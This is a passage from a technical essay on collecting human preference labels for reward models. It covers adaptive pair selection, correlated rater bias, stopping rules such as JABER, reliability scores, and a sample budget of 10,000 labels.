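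Ratings avoid the concentration on near-ties because each question concerns one output. But a rater who overvalues length in comparisons will also overvalue it on a five-point scale. Non-experts may also find ratings harder than comparisons. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023), crowd workers judged students' short answers correctly 86% of the time when they compared them and 73% of the time when they sorted them into categories. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.66 for categories. The researchers decided which judgments were correct, so any mistake they shared with the workers would have counted as correct.

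Comparing outputs that differ greatly in quality seems safest when the main concern is a bias the raters share, but it reveals little about how to order two good outputs. This approach succeeded in ActiveUltraFeedback, but a single AI judge supplied the labels, so the result doesn't show whether it would help with a team of human raters.

### Tests with labels from people

Zhou and Biyik also tested PreferenceEKF and the four competing methods on crowd workers' labels for 12 control tasks, with five runs per task. No method predicted the labels well. None did better with adaptive than with random selection, although three of the five clearly had on simulated labels.

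The researchers suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a model of a single rater can't represent. Suppose half the workers choose A over B 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time. The pooled answers split evenly, as they would for a tie. PreferenceEKF's normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't give high probability to two opposing sets of preferences without also giving high probability to those in between.

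*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) offers some support for this explanation. In its synthetic experiments, learning failed when the assumed model of the raters was wrong. The paper describes it as a difficult open problem to find groups of raters from their answers alone.

But Zhou and Biyik didn't test their explanation, and ordinary noise could have produced the same result. A noisy test set also lowers the best possible score, which in their study was the average log probability a model gave to the workers' choices. If workers chose the more popular option 73% of the time in every pair, a perfect model would score −0.58, not far above the −0.69 for guessing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could run the test on one worker at a time. If adaptive selection helped with single workers but not with the pooled labels, differences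 between workers would be the likely cause.

The labels probably came from a dataset that Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) released in *Uni-RLHF*. They filtered the crowd workers' answers in two rounds to reduce noise. If these were the labels, adaptive selection failed to help even after filtering had removed many of the worst answers. Yuan and colleagues also cite a study in which simulated labels often disagreed with experts' labels, so savings in simulations may not carry over to people.

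The selection rule also mattered on simulated labels. Only information gain matched or beat random selection for all five of Zhou and Biyik's methods. Predictive entropy, which favours near-ties, gave the worst results overall.

*Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (2015) also tested a rule of this kind, a variant of uncertainty sampling, and found that it performed "extremely poorly" on GIFGIF, a collection of people's choices between animated images. The paper reports that adaptive selection helps more when there is less noise. This would fit the PreferenceEKF results, though it doesn't show that noise caused them.

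BAL-PM's 33% saving shows that adaptive selection can still work with human answers. Its raters had closer supervision than most crowd workers, but the method also avoided repeated prompts, so the raters alone may not explain the different result.

### Stopping too early

To save labels, a developer can stop asking about a pair once its order seems clear. A stopping rule that treats correlated answers as independent will stop too soon. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.2, a 95% confidence interval calculated this way would contain the true value 76% of the time. With 100 answers, the figure would fall to 33%.

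Suppose nine of ten raters prefer A, and the developer stops when the vote differs from an even split by at least 1.96 standard errors. If the answers are independent, the difference is 2.5 standard errors and the developer stops. If the answers have a correlation of 0.2, the difference is only 1.5, which is too small to stop. With a correlation of 0.3, even a unanimous vote from an unlimited number of such raters would reach only about 1.8, so the developer would need another source of evidence.

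*JABER* studies this problem for a label that someone has already assigned. After each new judgment, the system can accept the label, ask for another check, obtain a replacement label, send the case for a final decision or leave it unresolved. It chooses using a joint posterior over whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is active.

In the model, a reviewer without bias supports a correct label with probability σ(w) and a wrong one with probability σ(−w). A bias of strength d in favour of the wrong label changes the second probability to σ(−w + d). If w is 1 and d is 2, reviewers with this bias support the wrong label 73% of the time, as often as they would support a correct label without bias.

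Suppose the label is wrong and the bias is active. A system that assumes independent reviewers adds 1 to the log-odds that the label is correct after each supporting answer and subtracts 1 after each opposing one. The log-odds rise by an average of 0.46 per answer. If the system starts at a probability of 50%, the log-odds average 4.6 after ten answers, which corresponds to a 99% probability that the wrong label is correct. *JABER* proves that this probability tends to 100% whenever d is greater than w.

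The joint posterior avoids this false certainty. If the label initially has a 50% chance of being correct and the bias has a 25% chance of being active, the probability that the label is correct levels off at 75%, however many more reviewers answer. Their answers rule out the other combinations of label and bias but can't distinguish between the two that predict the same responses.

Explanations that make only slightly different predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. If d is 2.2 instead of 2, the system needs about 800 reviews on average to shift the odds between them by a factor of 20. A replacement label from a source with a different sensitivity to the bias can be much more informative.

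One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The book was published that day, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct. But the researchers had given the reviewing models a background text with the wrong date, and both a check and a replacement label supported the claim. The system estimated a probability of 0.756 that the new, wrong label was correct. It then sent the case to a model that had not seen the misleading text, and that model restored the correct label.

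*JABER*'s measured benefits depended on the cost of errors. In one simulation, where accepting a wrong label cost 80 times as much as a check, *JABER* accepted wrong labels in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a system that assumed independence. When an error cost 20 times as much as a check, *JABER* accepted more wrong labels (26.4% compared with 22.1%) but had slightly lower total costs because it spent less on reviews.

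In a small test with real AI judgments on 40 factual claims, *JABER* made no errors and the independent version made one. A plan that fixed the order of reviews in advance did exactly as well as *JABER*. None of these experiments used a live crowd, and the proofs assume that the strengths of the bias and of the reviewers' judgments are known, whereas a developer would have to estimate both.

A method can also be too cautious. In a test on health questions, *JABER* estimated from a small calibration set that replacement labels were right 73% of the time, and left all 80 cases unresolved. They were actually right 80% of the time, so using them would have cost less than leaving the cases unresolved whenever the labels were cheap.

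### Reliability scores as a stopping rule

Researchers who use comparisons to grade schoolwork often judge progress by scale separation reliability, an estimate of the share of variation in estimated scores that comes from true differences in quality. Adaptive selection can inflate this figure, so a developer who stops collecting comparisons when it reaches 0.9, for example, may stop too early.

*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reanalyses a study that followed up simulations of this inflation. In one part of the study, an adaptive system chose pairs from 150 English essays for 18 judges to compare. The essays came from GCSEs, exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Other parts used random and fixed pairs. The reanalysis finds signs of bias in the original estimates, especially for the adaptive pairs, and attributes the bias to too weak a penalty on extreme scores.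 A suitable penalty may correct part of the problem.

The study also had ordinary rater problems. One judge left late in the process, and the researchers excluded another who was inconsistent with the rest and averaged one second per judgment. In an adaptive dataset, removing such a judge's answers afterwards doesn't undo their influence on the questions that other judges received.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) cites evidence that scale separation reliability closely predicts how well two halves of a group of judges agree. But two halves that share a preference for length would also agree closely. The paper recommends measures based on the remaining uncertainty about the ranking. These suit an adaptive method better, but they still depend on the noise model behind the posterior.

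A more cautious rule would use the effective number of answers, require support from at least two separate groups of raters, and allow a pair to remain unresolved. The developer can also reopen a sample of settled pairs later to check whether raters' criteria have changed.

### Another answer or another pair

If the aim is only to train a reward model, labeling a new pair is usually more useful than labeling the same pair again, because the new pair also adds new features. Correlated errors widen this difference. If errors on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, a second answer adds only 0.67 times as much information as an independent answer, and a fourth adds 0.36 times as much.

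A repeat judgment sometimes adds almost no information. In *JABER*'s analysis of LLMBar, a test of AI judges against human preferences, later judges supported the initial choice in 68.8% of cases when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong. Their agreement was therefore no apparent evidence of accuracy, although the second figure is uncertain because only 18 initial choices were wrong.

Repeats are still necessary for measuring noise. To find a shared bias, the developer should repeat pairs across groups of raters that differ in ways that might matter, such as employer, instructions or training.

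Comparing overall agreement within and between groups is a weak test. Suppose one group adds 0.5 points for length and the other adds nothing, and the pairs come from the same random pool as before. Average agreement would be only about 1 percentage point higher within the groups than between them, but the first group would choose the longer output about 9 percentage points more often than the second. The developer should therefore compare how often each group favours specific features, such as length or a confident tone. This comparison can't detect a preference that both groups share equally.

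### A budget of 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer can buy 10,000 labels and doesn't know whether adaptive selection will work with the available raters. One reasonable split is:

| Purpose | Labels | Raters | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptively chosen pairs | 5,500 | Main team | Yes |
| Random reserve | 2,000 | Main team | Yes |
| Repeats of 500 random pairs | 1,000 | Two separate groups | Yes |
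| Anchor pairs | 500 | Main team | No |
| Held-out test on random pairs | 1,000 | Independent raters | No |

The numbers come from judgment rather than formal optimisation. A developer with experienced raters and earlier evidence of savings could use a larger adaptive share.

The random reserve keeps clear pairs and unusual outputs in the training data. If the developer spreads it over the whole project, it also provides a stream of questions with roughly constant difficulty. Halfway through, the developer can test the selection rule directly by training one reward model on 1,000 random labels from the reserve and another on 1,000 adaptive ones, then comparing them on the held-out pairs.

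That comparison can detect only large differences. With 1,000 test answers, a measured accuracy of 70% has a 95% interval of about 2.8 points either way. If the two models' predictions differ on 15% of the pairs, the interval for the difference in accuracy is about 2.4 points either way. Adaptive selection could save many labels and still improve accuracy by less than that, so a tie doesn't prove that it has failed, though a clear loss is a good reason to switch to random pairs.

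The 500 anchor answers give similarly limited precision. If raters split almost evenly, the 95% interval for their preference rate is about 4.4 points either way for the whole project. But detecting drift requires comparing different periods. Over ten weeks, each week would have only 50 anchor answers and an interval of about 14 points either way. Answers from the same person are also correlated, which widens the intervals. If 25 raters each gave 20 answers, with a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same rater, the interval for the whole project would widen from 4.4 to about 6.1 points either way.

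Clearer anchors are better for detecting fatigue. On the pairs described earlier, halving a rater's reliability lowers accuracy from 92% to 77%. Comparing two fortnights of 100 answers each gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting that drop. With so few answers, looking for a small number of serious changes is better than estimating every rater's drift.

In the repeats, each group answers all 500 pairs once. The interval for the difference in how often the two groups choose the longer output is about 6 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to give a good chance of detecting the 9-point difference in the earlier example.

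The test raters should not share a supervisor, instructions or a chatbot with the main team, or they may approve the same mistakes. The developer should keep their answers out of training and pair selection. To look for a bias that all the groups share, the developer can lengthen responses in some test pairs without adding useful content.

These checks take 2,500 labels, including the repeats, and leave 7,500 for adaptive and random questions. If adaptive selection reduced the number of labels needed by 33%, as BAL-PM did, the 5,500 adaptive labels would be equivalent to about 8,200 random ones. Adding the 2,000 random labels would bring the total to about 10,200. If adaptive selection saved nothing, as in PreferenceEKF's crowd-label test, the total would be equivalent to 7,500 random labels. It could be lower still if raters share a bias and the selection rule favours near-ties, and only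 the repeats and the held-out test would be likely to show this.
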